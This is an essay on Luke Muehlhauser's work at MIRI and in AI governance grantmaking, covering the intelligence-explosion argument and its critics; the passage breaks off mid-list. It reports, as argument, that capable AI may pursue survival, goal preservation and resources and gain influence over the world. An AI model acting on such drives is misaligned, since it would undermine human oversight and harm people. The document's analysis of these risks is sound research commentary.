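# Luke Muehlhauser's influence on AI safety strategy and AI governance

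## AI risk before 2011 and Muehlhauser's management of MIRI

Luke Muehlhauser leads grantmaking on AI governance and international policy at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. He previously ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California. For years, MIRI was one of very few organisations working on the danger that a very capable AI might pose to humanity. Muehlhauser has shaped the field by managing MIRI, writing about AI risk and how to address it, developing a rule for choosing what to fund, and funding organisations and careers.

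Muehlhauser joined MIRI as an intern in April 2011, when it was still called the Singularity Institute. He became a research fellow that September and executive director in November. In May 2015 he announced he was leaving to become a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, which had grown out of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and the researcher Nate Soares succeeded him in June. According to his staff profile, Coefficient Giving's *Luke Muehlhauser*, he investigated the social sciences, forecasting and animal consciousness before he came to lead the AI governance grants.

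### What AI risk meant in 2011

Around 2011, people who spoke of "AI risk" usually meant the danger of an "intelligence explosion", in which researchers build a machine that designs AI systems better than they do. The machine would improve its own design, each version would be better at making the next, and it would soon surpass humans at nearly everything. The outcome would depend on the machine's goals, and nobody knew how to write down what people value in a form that a machine could safely pursue. A system could follow its instructions exactly and still wreck most of what its makers cared about. The institute used the term "Friendly AI" for a system whose goals would stay good for people even as it rewrote itself.

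Three kinds of work grew out of this worry. Technical safety is the mathematics and engineering of building systems that do what people intend. AI strategy is research on who should do what, and in what order, so that the arrival of very powerful AI goes well. AI governance covers the norms, policies, laws, processes and institutions that affect what AI does to society. For example, a proof that a program keeps its goals when it rewrites itself is part of technical safety, whether to publish the proof is a question of strategy, and a law requiring companies to test whether their programs keep their goals is part of governance. Muehlhauser dealt with technical safety and strategy at MIRI, and governance became his main work only at Open Philanthropy.

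Hardly anyone worked on AI risk full time. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) described the institute as the only organisation dedicated to mitigating catastrophic risks from AI. This was a slight overstatement, since the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, under the philosopher Nick Bostrom, also worked on the subject. A year later Muehlhauser named the two as the organisations working most directly on it.

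The writer and researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. The institute originally aimed to build a Friendly AI itself, but by 2006 most of its effort went into outreach. It ran the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that drew about a thousand people, and LessWrong, a website about clear reasoning that Yudkowsky started in 2009. Many of the institute's donors and recruits came from LessWrong.

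### Putting the institute in order

When Muehlhauser joined, the organisation had no working donor database, no staff work logs and little idea of what its projects cost. In 2009 it lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget of $541,080. Yudkowsky gave the reason for these problems in a 2012 LessWrong comment: "I didn't have the ability to run this organization". Muehlhauser had no management experience either. He said in the same discussion that he read what experts said about a problem, asked people who had solved it before, and did what they told him. He remarked that most of the missing procedures were in a beginner's guide to running nonprofits.

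Muehlhauser made his first large contribution, to the institute's first strategic plan, before he had any authority there. The plan was published in August 2011, three months before he became director, with an opening letter signed by Michael Vassar, then the institute's president. *Singularity Institute Strategic Plan 2011* (2011), the announcement on LessWrong, thanked the staff and volunteers, especially Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, a fellow intern who became director of development. The plan had three parts: solve research problems in Friendly AI, gather people and money, and improve the organisation. The last part included basic measures such as a whistleblower policy, audited accounts and a list of board members on the website.

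As director, Muehlhauser then made the institute more open. He answered supporters' questions in a two-part public session in December 2011 and January 2012, took questions on Reddit that August, and published monthly progress reports that later became a newsletter. Three or four people now checked the bank accounts regularly. In *Revisiting SI's 2011 strategic plan*, published in July 2012, Muehlhauser (2012) reviewed the plan goal by goal. He reported more peer-reviewed publications that year than in all earlier years together, a cleaned-up donor database and new lines of credit. He also listed failures: almost no work on estimating the level of AI risk, no grant applications, no audit yet, and a $46,000 pledge that a donor never paid. Overall, he judged that the institute was somewhat behind where he had hoped, which he blamed largely on the effort of launching the Center for Applied Rationality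 (CFAR), a separate organisation that took over the institute's training in reasoning.

### Karnofsky's critique and the reply

The hardest outside look at the institute came in the middle of these repairs. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and later led Open Philanthropy, had been following it for some time. In a post on the GiveWell blog, GiveWell (2010), he had already called the risks of AI enormous and deserving of serious discussion, while doubting that a donor could do much good by giving to the institute. In May 2012 he set out his reasons at length. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, made three objections to its arguments:

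- An AI built to maximise a supposedly Friendly goal would still be extremely dangerous. He put the chance of a bad outcome above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.
- The institute ignored the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps works out a good route and shows it to the user, who may ignore it. An agent works out the best action and carries it out. Karnofsky thought that a very capable AI could run as a tool, far more safely.
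- The institute's scenario needed many particular things to happen, and he thought it over 90% likely that its idea of Friendliness would turn out irrelevant.

He also criticised the organisation itself. He wrote that the institute had produced an enormous amount of argument without clearly answering these objections, had few impressive endorsements, and set itself no tests that it could fail. In his view, its staff seemed to believe without good evidence that they were more rational than other people, and they spent most of their time on activities other than research. He wrote that the theft pointed to a major failure of hiring or internal controls. He advised donors who cared about such risks to put their money in a fund for later use. But he considered the new executive director and development director a step forward, though too new to judge.

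Muehlhauser had read a draft of Karnofsky's post and conceded a good deal before publication. Karnofsky quoted him in the post as agreeing that the complaints were either correct, "especially re: past organizational competence", or wrong in ways the institute had never clearly explained. In his full answer, *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, Muehlhauser (2012) granted that the institute's arguments were often vague, that it had not tried hard for endorsements, and that its people, himself included, had often overestimated their own rationality. He pointed to his recent attempts to explain the arguments more clearly, including a 2012 chapter with Anna Salamon.

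He still disagreed on the substance. Following a separate reply by Yudkowsky, he argued that tools have hidden dangers too, and that somebody will build agents anyway because they are more useful. Either way, he argued, the world would need specialists in AI risk. He wrote that the years of outreach had been necessary because a research team would need a few million dollars a year and gifted mathematicians who cared about the problem, and the institute had had neither.

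In the discussion below the reply, Karnofsky still held that the broader the institute's mission, the more impressive its team should have to be. That seems right, and the institute could not meet that standard through better bookkeeping. But Muehlhauser could act on Karnofsky's complaint about activities that did not match the mission.

### The turn to mathematics

By his own account, Muehlhauser had been pushing for a shift from outreach to research since he became director, so he did not get the idea from the critique. Launching CFAR removed one distraction. On 6 December 2012 Singularity University, a separate organisation with a similar name, announced that it had acquired the Singularity Summit. This went against the 2011 plan, which had treated the Summit as one of the institute's top priorities and a growing source of funds. On 30 January 2013 the Singularity Institute renamed itself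 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and in April Muehlhauser announced that it would do less outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI.

The new programme had started with an experiment in November 2012, when Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff, Paul Christiano and Mihály Barasz spent a week on a single problem. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) reported a result that the four judged worth one to three papers. The logician Alfred Tarski had shown that a consistent and reasonably expressive formal language cannot define its own truth. The group found that a system which assigns probabilities to its sentences can come very close to doing so.

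A three-week workshop in April 2013 continued this work and made progress on two further problems. The first was how an AI that rewrites itself can trust its successor's reasoning. If both reason by formal proof in the same system, they run into a theorem by Martin Löb, which implies that a consistent system cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. The second was how programs that can read each other's code might cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other. These were toy problems, but MIRI bet that a theory of safe self-improving AI would need answers to them.

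The figures below come from Muehlhauser's own annual accounts in the fundraising (2014) and research parts of MIRI's *2013 in Review* and in MIRI's *2014 review* (2015).

| | To the end of 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions | about $0.9 million in 2012 (implied by the reported growth) | about $1.57 million, March 2013 to February 2014 | $1.24 million |
| Technical papers and reports | three "somewhat technical" papers, plus philosophical work | 10, of which 7 were very short | 14 |
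| Research workshops | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Full-time technical researchers at year's end | – | 1 | 3, and a fourth by March 2015 |

### Did he turn MIRI around?

People close to MIRI have said so. Soares (2015), in *Taking the reins at MIRI*, wrote that it had "improved greatly" under his predecessor, Muehlhauser. Krakovna (2015), writing for the Future of Life Institute, a partner organisation, praised Muehlhauser's "awesome job" in *MIRI's New Executive Director*. Farewell notes from a successor and a friendly partner are weak evidence, so this section assesses each part of the claim separately.

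There is a good case that Muehlhauser improved MIRI's administration. Nobody seems to dispute that the institute had been badly run or that it became an ordinary, functioning nonprofit. The operations part of his *2013 in Review* (2013) describes a working payroll system, time tracking, an office near the Berkeley campus and an exemption from the cap on US work visas for skilled foreigners. Others were also responsible for the improvement. Amy Willey had uncovered the theft as an intern in 2009 and then built up the board and the financial reports before Muehlhauser arrived. Helm worked beside him throughout, and by late 2013 Malo Bourgon and Alex Vermeer were doing most of the testing and installing of new systems.

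He also admitted that the improvements had taken up too much of the executives' time, and that MIRI had therefore made little progress on measuring its own performance until very recently. Karnofsky had made a similar complaint about feedback a year and a half earlier, and MIRI had still largely not addressed it.

Muehlhauser's effect on fundraising is less clear. Contributions grew by about 75% in 2013, but $525,000 of that year's total was a cryptocurrency gift from a new donor, Jed McCaleb. Without it, they grew by about 17%. Even that comparison is unreliable, because some earlier donors had been paying for the Summit or for work that CFAR took over. In 2014, donations excluding McCaleb's grew only slightly, and MIRI fell far short of its target. When MIRI asked its larger donors how they had first come across it, 21 of about 35 named Yudkowsky's blog posts and four named his Harry Potter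 fan fiction. About half of them also mentioned their excitement about the new technical focus, so Muehlhauser's change of direction probably helped to keep donors whom Yudkowsky's writing had attracted.

MIRI published more research under Muehlhauser, who thought that it had made about as much public progress on Friendly AI in 2013 as in the previous twelve years combined. He added that, counting unpublished work, Yudkowsky alone had achieved far more in those twelve years than MIRI and its workshops did in 2013. Of the 35 researchers who attended that year's workshops, three were faculty members at the rank of assistant professor or above. Leading researchers whom Muehlhauser hoped to recruit often told him that the work was not formal or clear enough. He judged that the research programme grew more slowly in 2014 than he had planned, mostly for lack of staff.

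Outsiders stayed sceptical of MIRI's research for longer than they did of its management. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in August 2016 "despite our strong reservations about the technical research we reviewed", as quoted in Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In October 2017 it gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, partly because a machine learning researcher it considered outstanding had reviewed MIRI's paper "Logical Induction" very positively. The paper is about how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them.

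The paper appeared in September 2016, more than a year after Muehlhauser left, and he is not among its authors. But two of its five authors, Scott Garrabrant and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, had been visiting researchers at MIRI in 2014, and a third was Soares, whom MIRI hired after a workshop in December 2013. This is probably the best evidence that his management led to better research, through recruitment. The grants are weaker evidence, since none of the reasons given for the 2017 grant concerned management and he was by then on Open Philanthropy's staff.

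AI risk suddenly became a prominent subject in 2014 and early 2015. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in mid-2014, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk spoke publicly about the danger, and in January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought leading AI researchers to a conference in Puerto Rico. MIRI credited the surge in attention mostly to other people, in a year when its own outreach shrank. Some of the credit belongs to MIRI's earlier work. According to the Timelines history, the Singularity Summit, which MIRI had sold, was a key cause of the physicist Max Tegmark's interest and so of the Future of Life Institute's founding. Muehlhauser's MIRI was at least ready when the attention came. Soares and colleagues wrote six papers for the Puerto Rico meeting, and the research priorities document that came out of it cited them extensively.

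None of this can explain the improvements of 2012 and 2013, which came too early, but it may well explain part of the later growth. MIRI (2018) reported spending of $2.1 million in 2017 and $3.5 million in 2018, well above what it had raised in any year under Muehlhauser.

Soares at first continued the strategy he inherited. MIRI added a research agenda on machine learning in 2016, gave it little attention from 2017 after two researchers left, and in 2018 stopped publishing most of its results by default. At the end of 2020 it acknowledged slow progress on the research directions it had begun in 2017. By 2024 it had prioritized public communication and policy over technical research, largely reversing the shift Muehlhauser made in 2013. Its tax filings, compiled in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, show expenses of $6.51 million that year against revenue of $1.53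 million.

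## The argument for an intelligence explosion and the first strategy agendas

The chapter that Muehlhauser cited in his reply to Karnofsky appeared in *Singularity Hypotheses*, an academic anthology in which critics replied to some of the essays. His co-author, Anna Salamon, was a colleague who co-founded CFAR. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, defend three claims:

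- There is a substantial chance that people will build human-level AI before 2100.
- If they do, there is a good chance that an intelligence explosion will carry AI far past human ability.
- An uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, though a controlled one would do enormous good.

### From human-level AI to catastrophe

Muehlhauser and Salamon define human-level AI as a system that matches or exceeds people at nearly every mental task of interest. They give no date for its arrival and concede that experts often predict AI little better than chance. They list things that could slow progress, such as an end to cheap hardware gains, a shortage of easy discoveries, social collapse or a decision to hold back. They also list things that could speed it up, including faster chips, better algorithms, bigger datasets, advances in neuroscience and the rewards for getting there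 first. They conclude that nobody should be confident either that human-level AI will arrive this century or that it won't. They argue that this uncertainty doesn't excuse refusing to predict, because anyone who decides whether to fund safety research is already acting on a guess about timing.

There is evidence for many items on these lists, and the record of computer hardware is especially good, but the evidence does not settle how much weight each item deserves. "Substantial chance" is a judgement that two people made after looking at a list. A newcomer to the subject who read a draft on LessWrong wrote that the conclusion did not clearly follow from what came before it, which seems fair.

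Muehlhauser and Salamon then describe what a machine at the human level would have that people lack. The main advantages are these:

- A skull limits the size of a brain, but a computer can fill a warehouse.
- Signals travel along nerve fibres at 75 metres per second or less, and software can move to faster machines whenever they appear.
- A human expert needs decades of education. Anyone with spare hardware can copy a program.
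- Programmers can edit a program and test the result far more easily than anyone can alter a brain.
- A hundredfold pay rise does not give a person a hundred times as many working hours. A group of copies with the same goals could spend the money on a hundred times as much work.

Few people would dispute any one of these facts, but their combined implications are less clear. Another reader of the draft pointed out that identical copies would often duplicate each other's work and share blind spots, so a billion copies of Einstein might all ignore quantum physics.

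The explosion would come from a feedback loop in which each AI designs a better one. Muehlhauser and Salamon could support this only by reasoning, because in 2012 no machine had done it on any useful scale. They also used the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's argument that a system will usually achieve more of its final goal, whatever that is, by surviving, keeping the goal unchanged, gathering resources and becoming smarter. A capable system would therefore have a reason to start the loop without anyone telling it to.

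People could not bargain with such a machine, since it could produce anything they offered more efficiently. Unless its designers had made it preserve what people value, it might destroy those things, and people too, as a side effect of pursuing something else. Muehlhauser and Salamon cite psychological evidence that human preferences are inconsistent and hard to write down. Their conclusion that such a machine could be lethal again rests on reasoning about systems that nobody had built.

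They mainly recommend "differential intellectual progress", meaning that work on AI safety should advance faster than work on AI capabilities. They also prefer an AI with a transparent design and explicit goals to one that imitates the brain or emerges from simulated evolution, because programmers may find no place in a brain-like or evolved system to specify its goals. One reader of a draft objected that if only the careful groups hold back, others will take the lead. Muehlhauser discusses this problem in his strategy agendas as the danger of an arms race.

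### Hanson's reply

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, replied in the same volume, and a LessWrong user later reposted the full reply as *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import”*. Hanson thinks the worry has little to do with AI. He argues that human power has grown faster and faster and values have changed faster too, so people now share more of their lives with successors who are stronger and want different things. Parents have always tried to pass on their values, with modest success.

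Hanson reads Muehlhauser and Salamon as finding this unacceptable and wanting the world to hold back more capable successors until someone can fix their values in advance. He calls people who want this "value totalitarians". He doubts the plan is feasible, because either every team would have to agree to use good values or the first successful team would have to stop all the others. He is also wary of the concentrated power the attempt would require, though he grants that the idea belongs among the options.

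The person who reposted the reply also answered it. We could call a computer virus our descendant, but that would give us no reason to treat it like a child, so Hanson needs to show that AI resembles children in the ways that matter. Designers also cannot avoid shaping a system's values, since building one that is hostile to people shapes them just as much as building a friendly one. This seems a good answer to the charge of brainwashing, because a program, unlike a child, does not start with most of human nature already in place.

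The answer does not address Hanson's worry about power. A team that could stop every other team might impose its own wishes on the world even if its AI worked perfectly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought, lists this danger, a takeover by the people who control superintelligence, separately from a takeover by AI.

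### Thorstad's case against fast growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, disputes the intelligence explosion itself. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but asks why their intelligence should then keep growing at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude greater than ours. Even if it doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. In a model of Bostrom's, it grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad thinks a claim this unusual needs very strong evidence, and that its proponents have not supplied it.

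Fast growth often levels off. A well-known model from 1960 had the world's population becoming infinite by 2026, but in 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Research also tends to get harder as the easy discoveries run out. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold, and the industry kept up Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity every two years, only by adding enormous amounts of money and labour. Muehlhauser and Salamon had themselves listed a shortage of easy discoveries among the things that might delay human-level AI, and it could also slow an AI doing research.

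The best answer is that AI would greatly increase the amount of research. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They expect AI research effort to grow at least 25-fold a year once it matches human effort, if current trends hold. The cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, and the computing power available for running models rises about 2.5-fold. At that rate, less than a year's growth would make up for an eighteenfold drop in productivity.

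These trends may not hold. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the gains from training to slow over the following decade, from more than tenfold a year to about fivefold. Their conclusion, a century of technological progress in under ten years, is also far weaker than growth towards infinity in 18 months. So Thorstad's objection is strong against the steepest models, but less so against Muehlhauser and Salamon's warning, because people could lose control of AI even if it progressed much more slowly.

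By late 2026 the feedback loop exists in part, but it still involves people. AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research. In July 2026, in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 AI company employees asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also take the automation of AI research seriously, but they expect the speed of AI's effects to depend on how quickly people and organisations change.

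Given these developments, a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100 looks like a cautious forecast. In the chapter, AI reaches the human level before it speeds up its own development, but AI actually began to help with AI research while it was still worse than people at many other jobs. These systems are large trained networks, closer to the opaque designs Muehlhauser and Salamon hoped to avoid than to the transparent ones they preferred.

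### Introductions for newcomers

Muehlhauser also wrote for a general audience. He produced a "Singularity FAQ" and an online book, *Facing the Singularity*, which became MIRI's *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* in 2013. Readers could pay what they wanted for the book, and others translated it into French and German. The new title dropped the word "Singularity", which many people associated with the inventor Ray Kurzweil's vision of accelerating change. Muehlhauser's argument did not depend on that vision.

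The opening chapter, *My Own Story*, indicates which readers he had in mind. Before he joined the institute, Muehlhauser ran Common Sense Atheism, a popular blog where he put philosophers' papers into plain English. On LessWrong, probably in 2010, he came across a paragraph from the 1960s in which the mathematician I. J. Good set out the idea of an intelligence explosion. The paragraph "ran me over like a train", he writes. He spent a week looking for counterarguments, then accepted that an intelligence explosion was likely if science continued to progress.

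Some readers of the atheism blog followed him to LessWrong because, he says, they trusted him to change his mind when he was wrong. He offers his record as a small piece of evidence for what he now believes, but advises readers to be very skeptical, which seems wise because a week is a short time to test such a big idea.

His page *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* lists objections with short replies. The physicist David Deutsch saw no reason to single out AI when the world already has billions of intelligent people. Muehlhauser replies that an AI's speed and ability to be copied would alone make a great difference. Hanson argued that minds, like cities, improve a bit at a time because their parts depend on one another. Muehlhauser answers that an explosion needs no single great breakthrough, only an AI that can improve itself in many ways quickly. Readers can find a particular objection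 in seconds, but some replies are too short to persuade anyone, such as his two-word answer, "Not true," to the claim that we would have seen an intelligence explosion by now if it were possible.

Yudkowsky had been making the same case for years, mostly in long series of blog posts that built on one another. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts in which the two argued over how suddenly AI would take off. A newcomer has to learn the vocabulary and keep track of a running dispute to follow them. Muehlhauser instead wrote pieces that could stand alone. He filled them with references to mainstream science and philosophy, and one LessWrong reader called one of his posts "almost ludicrously well-cited".

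### The strategy agendas

That post, *So You Want to Save the World* (2011), was also Muehlhauser's first attempt at a research agenda. He sorted the open problems into three groups: how to build a safe AI, what goals to give it, and strategy. He later acknowledged in *Proposal for “Open Problems in Friendly AI”* that he had mapped broad categories without explaining the technical research agenda, much of which he thought should stay secret.

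In 2012 he started a series on LessWrong called *AI Risk and Opportunity: A Strategic Analysis*. One instalment, *AI Risk & Opportunity: Questions We Want Answered*, posted on 1 April, lists 25 questions. He asked readers to pick out the three to five that they could most easily make progress on. The main ones, slightly condensed, are:

- How can anyone predict technological development?
- Which technologies should people speed up or slow down? For example, software copies of human brains might help to solve the problem of safe AI, or research on them might lead to dangerous brain-like AI first.
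- Which ideas are too dangerous to discuss in public?
- What would reduce the risk of an AI arms race, and how should safety researchers deal with governments and companies?
- Which problems must people solve themselves, and which can they leave to an AI?
- How sudden would an intelligence explosion be, and how far would slow real-world experiments hold it back?
- How should donors divide their money between research, recruitment and other work, and between AI and other threats to humanity?

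He did not get far with the answers. He later explained that other priorities had interrupted the series, and that continuing would take a lot of work until someone wrote up the standard background material.

By 2014 he was giving more practical advice. In the post *How to Study Superintelligence Strategy*, he suggested projects for people in different lines of work. He also wrote at least one detailed guide with Katja Grace, who co-founded AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI is likely to develop. *Project guide* proposes compiling a list of concrete ways in which an AI that outperforms people in every cognitive job might gain influence over world affairs. The researcher would collect ideas from experts, LessWrong and fiction, check which are plausible, leave out any that would be hazardous to publish, and write up the rest. The guide also names journals that might take the paper. A student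 could start work from this guide, which was hardly true of the 2012 list.

His question about forecasting is the easiest to trace in later work. AI Impacts made it a large part of its work, and Grace led a 2016 survey of AI researchers. According to Thorstad, the median respondent gave a 50% chance of human-level AI within 40 years, though the answers depended somewhat on how the survey framed the question. The list of key questions that AI Impacts updated in 2020 is mainly about what will happen, such as whether most advanced systems will be agents that pursue goals, whereas Muehlhauser's questions were mostly about what people should do. He and Grace worked together on these topics, so he plausibly had some influence on this work, but she had her own research programme.

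The question of what to leave to AI has also come up again. *Which questions can't we punt?* proposes concentrating on the period before AI makes strategic research a hundred times more abundant, a point perhaps five years away. MacAskill and Moorhouse likewise ask which preparations cannot wait for AI to help. The question is a natural one, and later writers may well have arrived at it without Muehlhauser. As for answers, he thought in 2021 that strategic clarity was still lacking.

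### How much was new?

The core of the 2012 chapter predated Muehlhauser's involvement. Salamon and Bostrom had published an extended abstract, *The Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, in January 2011, three months before he arrived as an intern. They already argued that software can run fast, that anyone can copy and edit it, and that an AI could enter a loop of self-improvement. They compared the danger to the way people pave over forests, without hating trees, to use the land for other things. They also called for research on stable, friendly designs and on how to prevent arms races.

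That December, Muehlhauser posted *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft #2* (2011), which listed Salamon as first author and him as second. Bostrom was no longer an author. The published version lists Muehlhauser first, which suggests that he did much of the later writing.

He seems to have turned a sketch into a survey. Salamon and Bostrom had written a single sentence on when human-level AI might come, and the chapter discusses it at length. The published claims are also more careful. The abstract described the range of scenarios without a fairly rapid takeoff as "comparatively small", while Muehlhauser and Salamon speak only of a good chance. "Differential intellectual progress" extends Bostrom's 2002 proposal to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones.

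The strategy lists were collective work too. Thirteen of the 25 questions on the 2012 list came from *So You Want to Save the World*, which credits many of its ideas to earlier writers, including Carl Shulman for his work on arms races. Nine more came from a workshop after the 2011 Singularity Summit. Still, Muehlhauser seems to have been the first to publish so many of these questions together and ask others to answer them.

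The evidence that Muehlhauser's work reached readers comes mostly from people close to him. Yudkowsky, his colleague, recommended the chapter in 2013 as a compact overview for readers waiting for Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. After that book came out, Grace ran an online reading group on it, and the suggestions for further research in posts such as *Superintelligence 27: Pathways and enablers* drew partly on Muehlhauser's 2014 list. Open Philanthropy's website holds a May 2016 copy of the timeline from *AI Risk & Opportunity: A Timeline of Early Ideas and Arguments* (Muehlhauser 2012), but he worked there by then. Academic philosophers have mostly responded to other writers. When Thorstad responded to the leading philosophical defences of the singularity hypothesis, he chose those of Bostrom and David Chalmers.

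## How Muehlhauser chose what to fund in AI governance

At Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser could fund work on the kinds of questions he had listed at MIRI, but he had few answers to guide him. In *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020), an Open Philanthropy essay for general readers, he explained how he dealt with this.

### A precedent from the Cold War

The essay opens with the break-up of the Soviet Union in 1991. The country had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons and over 600 tonnes of fissile material, some of which seemed likely to reach terrorists or hostile states. Two American foundations, Carnegie and MacArthur, paid for a task force on the problem. Ash Carter, a future US defence secretary, wrote its report with several colleagues. Carnegie's president arranged for them to present it to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, and Nunn later recalled its "astounding effect". Carter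 helped draft the law that the two senators introduced that year, which paid for former Soviet states to dismantle their stockpiles. By 2013 the programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads and 926 intercontinental missiles.

Muehlhauser told the story only to show that governing a technology can greatly reduce a catastrophic risk, and he added that he was not calling for AI arms control. In a footnote, he quotes Carter's recollection that the senators and their staff were already working on a similar scheme, so the foundations may deserve less credit than the story suggests. The case was also easier than AI in one respect, because hardly anyone doubted that securing loose warheads would be good. With many AI policies, Muehlhauser could not tell whether success would help or hurt.

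### Sign uncertainty

Muehlhauser looked for work that might improve the outcome of "transformative AI", meaning software that changes the world's course at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The definition came from his colleagues Ajeya Cotra and Holden Karnofsky. It does not require human-level ability. In Muehlhauser's worst-case example, a few narrow systems would qualify if they automated parts of American and Russian nuclear command and so caused a large nuclear war.

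This focus came from longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. Grantees did not have to share that view, and much of their work dealt with nearer problems. The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, has kept a similar focus. In its call for AI governance proposals, it excludes work without major relevance to global catastrophic risks but welcomes applicants who disagree with its staff.

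Funders and campaigners mostly pursue "intermediate goals", such as a particular regulation, that might improve the outcome later. Muehlhauser found it hard to say which of these were worth achieving. Tighter rules in the US and Europe might reduce the risk from AI or give an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. Faster AI progress might calm politics by making everyone richer, or it might leave too little time to make the systems safe. He used the term "sign uncertainty" for not knowing whether achieving a goal would do good or harm.

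He worked out what it costs with an imaginary grant of $1 million. Suppose the grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of social benefit and a 60% chance of doing nothing. Its expected value is

0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 0 = 40 units, or $25,000 per unit.

Now suppose that the grant also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, which leaves a 40% chance of nothing:

0.4 × 100 + 0.2 × (−100) + 0.4 × 0 = 20 units, or $50,000 per unit.

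The grant is still twice as likely to do great good as great harm, but each unit of benefit now costs twice as much. If the chance of harm rose to 30%, a unit would cost $100,000, and at 40% the grant would have no expected net benefit. Open Philanthropy funded only grants that it expected to do more than a certain amount of good per dollar, so it could reject a project that would probably help. It was willing to fund many failures for a few great successes, but that approach works much better when the failures are harmless.

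As Muehlhauser said, this is ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The inputs are the hard part, because nobody can reliably estimate the chance that a law passed today will make things worse decades from now. The example also leaves out timing. Governments and companies may make the important decisions while a funder waits for better estimates.

### Research, people and advice first

Muehlhauser's team tended to make four kinds of grants:

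- research on how AI might develop and which intermediate goals would help
- research and advocacy for the few goals that already looked good, such as better methods for gaining high confidence in advanced AI systems
- scholarships, career advice, professional networks and new institutions
- training and advice for governments and companies

Sign uncertainty helps explain these choices. In his example, a study that revealed in advance which projects would backfire would recover the lost 20 units. People whom the funder trains can also wait until the goals are clearer before they push for anything, while an advocate has to pick a goal now. Muehlhauser did not rule out advocacy, but in 2020 he had no concrete list of goals to advocate. His preferred grants also carry sign uncertainty, since a scholarship might start the career of someone who later speeds up dangerous work.

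The essay lists 37 grants made since 2015 at least partly to support AI governance, though Muehlhauser was not yet in charge of this work in 2015. He estimated that 22 of them were almost entirely for governance. One grant went to George Mason University for work by Robin Hanson, who criticized Muehlhauser's 2012 chapter.

In 2021 he wrote a franker account for readers familiar with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with given resources. He said that his team had struggled to find enough good grants, for three reasons:

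- Few people are sympathetic to longtermism. He guessed a few thousand worldwide, and only some of them had the skills and interest for AI governance.
- Nobody understood the situation well enough to know which intermediate goals were worth pursuing. He had spent hundreds of hours discussing this with experienced people in the field, and they did not agree even on whether faster AI progress would raise or lower the risk.
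- It was hard to design research projects that would clarify the goals if the researchers did not think about the problem from a longtermist perspective.

These problems make one another worse. The few people best placed to work out the goals cannot easily delegate the task, and without clear goals, a funder does not know what other work to pay people to do.

Muehlhauser suggested that people spend years building skills and a deserved reputation, so that they would be in useful positions during an "AI crunch time", a period of 1 to 20 years in which people might make the decisions that matter most. If such a period came before 2100, he thought it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last 2 to 15 years. He expected many of the main decisions to fall to technology and security officials in the US, China and a few other places, to AI companies with very large computing resources,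 and perhaps to a few chip firms.

He gave no argument for these dates, and his advice depends heavily on them. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields answered a survey before a summit. Their median date for a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level AI, was 2033. Someone who took Muehlhauser's advice in 2021 would have twelve years to gain influence before then, compared with seven for someone starting in 2026.

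One commenter was surprised to read that several people had tried to work out intermediate goals and found it very hard. The commenter had asked staff at several research organisations about gaps in the field and repeatedly heard that nobody was doing this work. The work also seemed fairly easy to the commenter, who expected everyone to agree, for example, that key decision-makers should be well equipped for a crunch time and that armies buying AI should have clear lines of responsibility.

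Muehlhauser replied that people had done a fair amount of this work in private, but it had usually failed to convince anyone who did not already agree. People did not even agree on the goal of making governments smarter about AI, although some doubters thought it unimportant rather than harmful. Both accounts could be true, but private work is hard for outsiders to check or build on, so the commenter had a good case for doing more of it in public.

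### Asking the field

Open Philanthropy then commissioned the think tank Rethink Priorities to study the problem. For its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* (2023), Rethink Priorities sent questions in October and November 2022 to 229 people with relevant knowledge and received 107 responses. The questions covered 53 possible goals and respondents' overall plans for getting through the arrival of transformative AI safely.

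Michael Aird, who helped to run the survey, described the main results in a podcast episode, Hear This Idea's *Michael Aird on Strategies for Reducing AI Existential Risk* (2023). As he recalled the question, respondents had to say how excited or worried they would be if Open Philanthropy spent $5 million a year on a goal for at least five years. These were among the most popular goals:

- make very large clusters of AI chips more secure and easier to monitor worldwide
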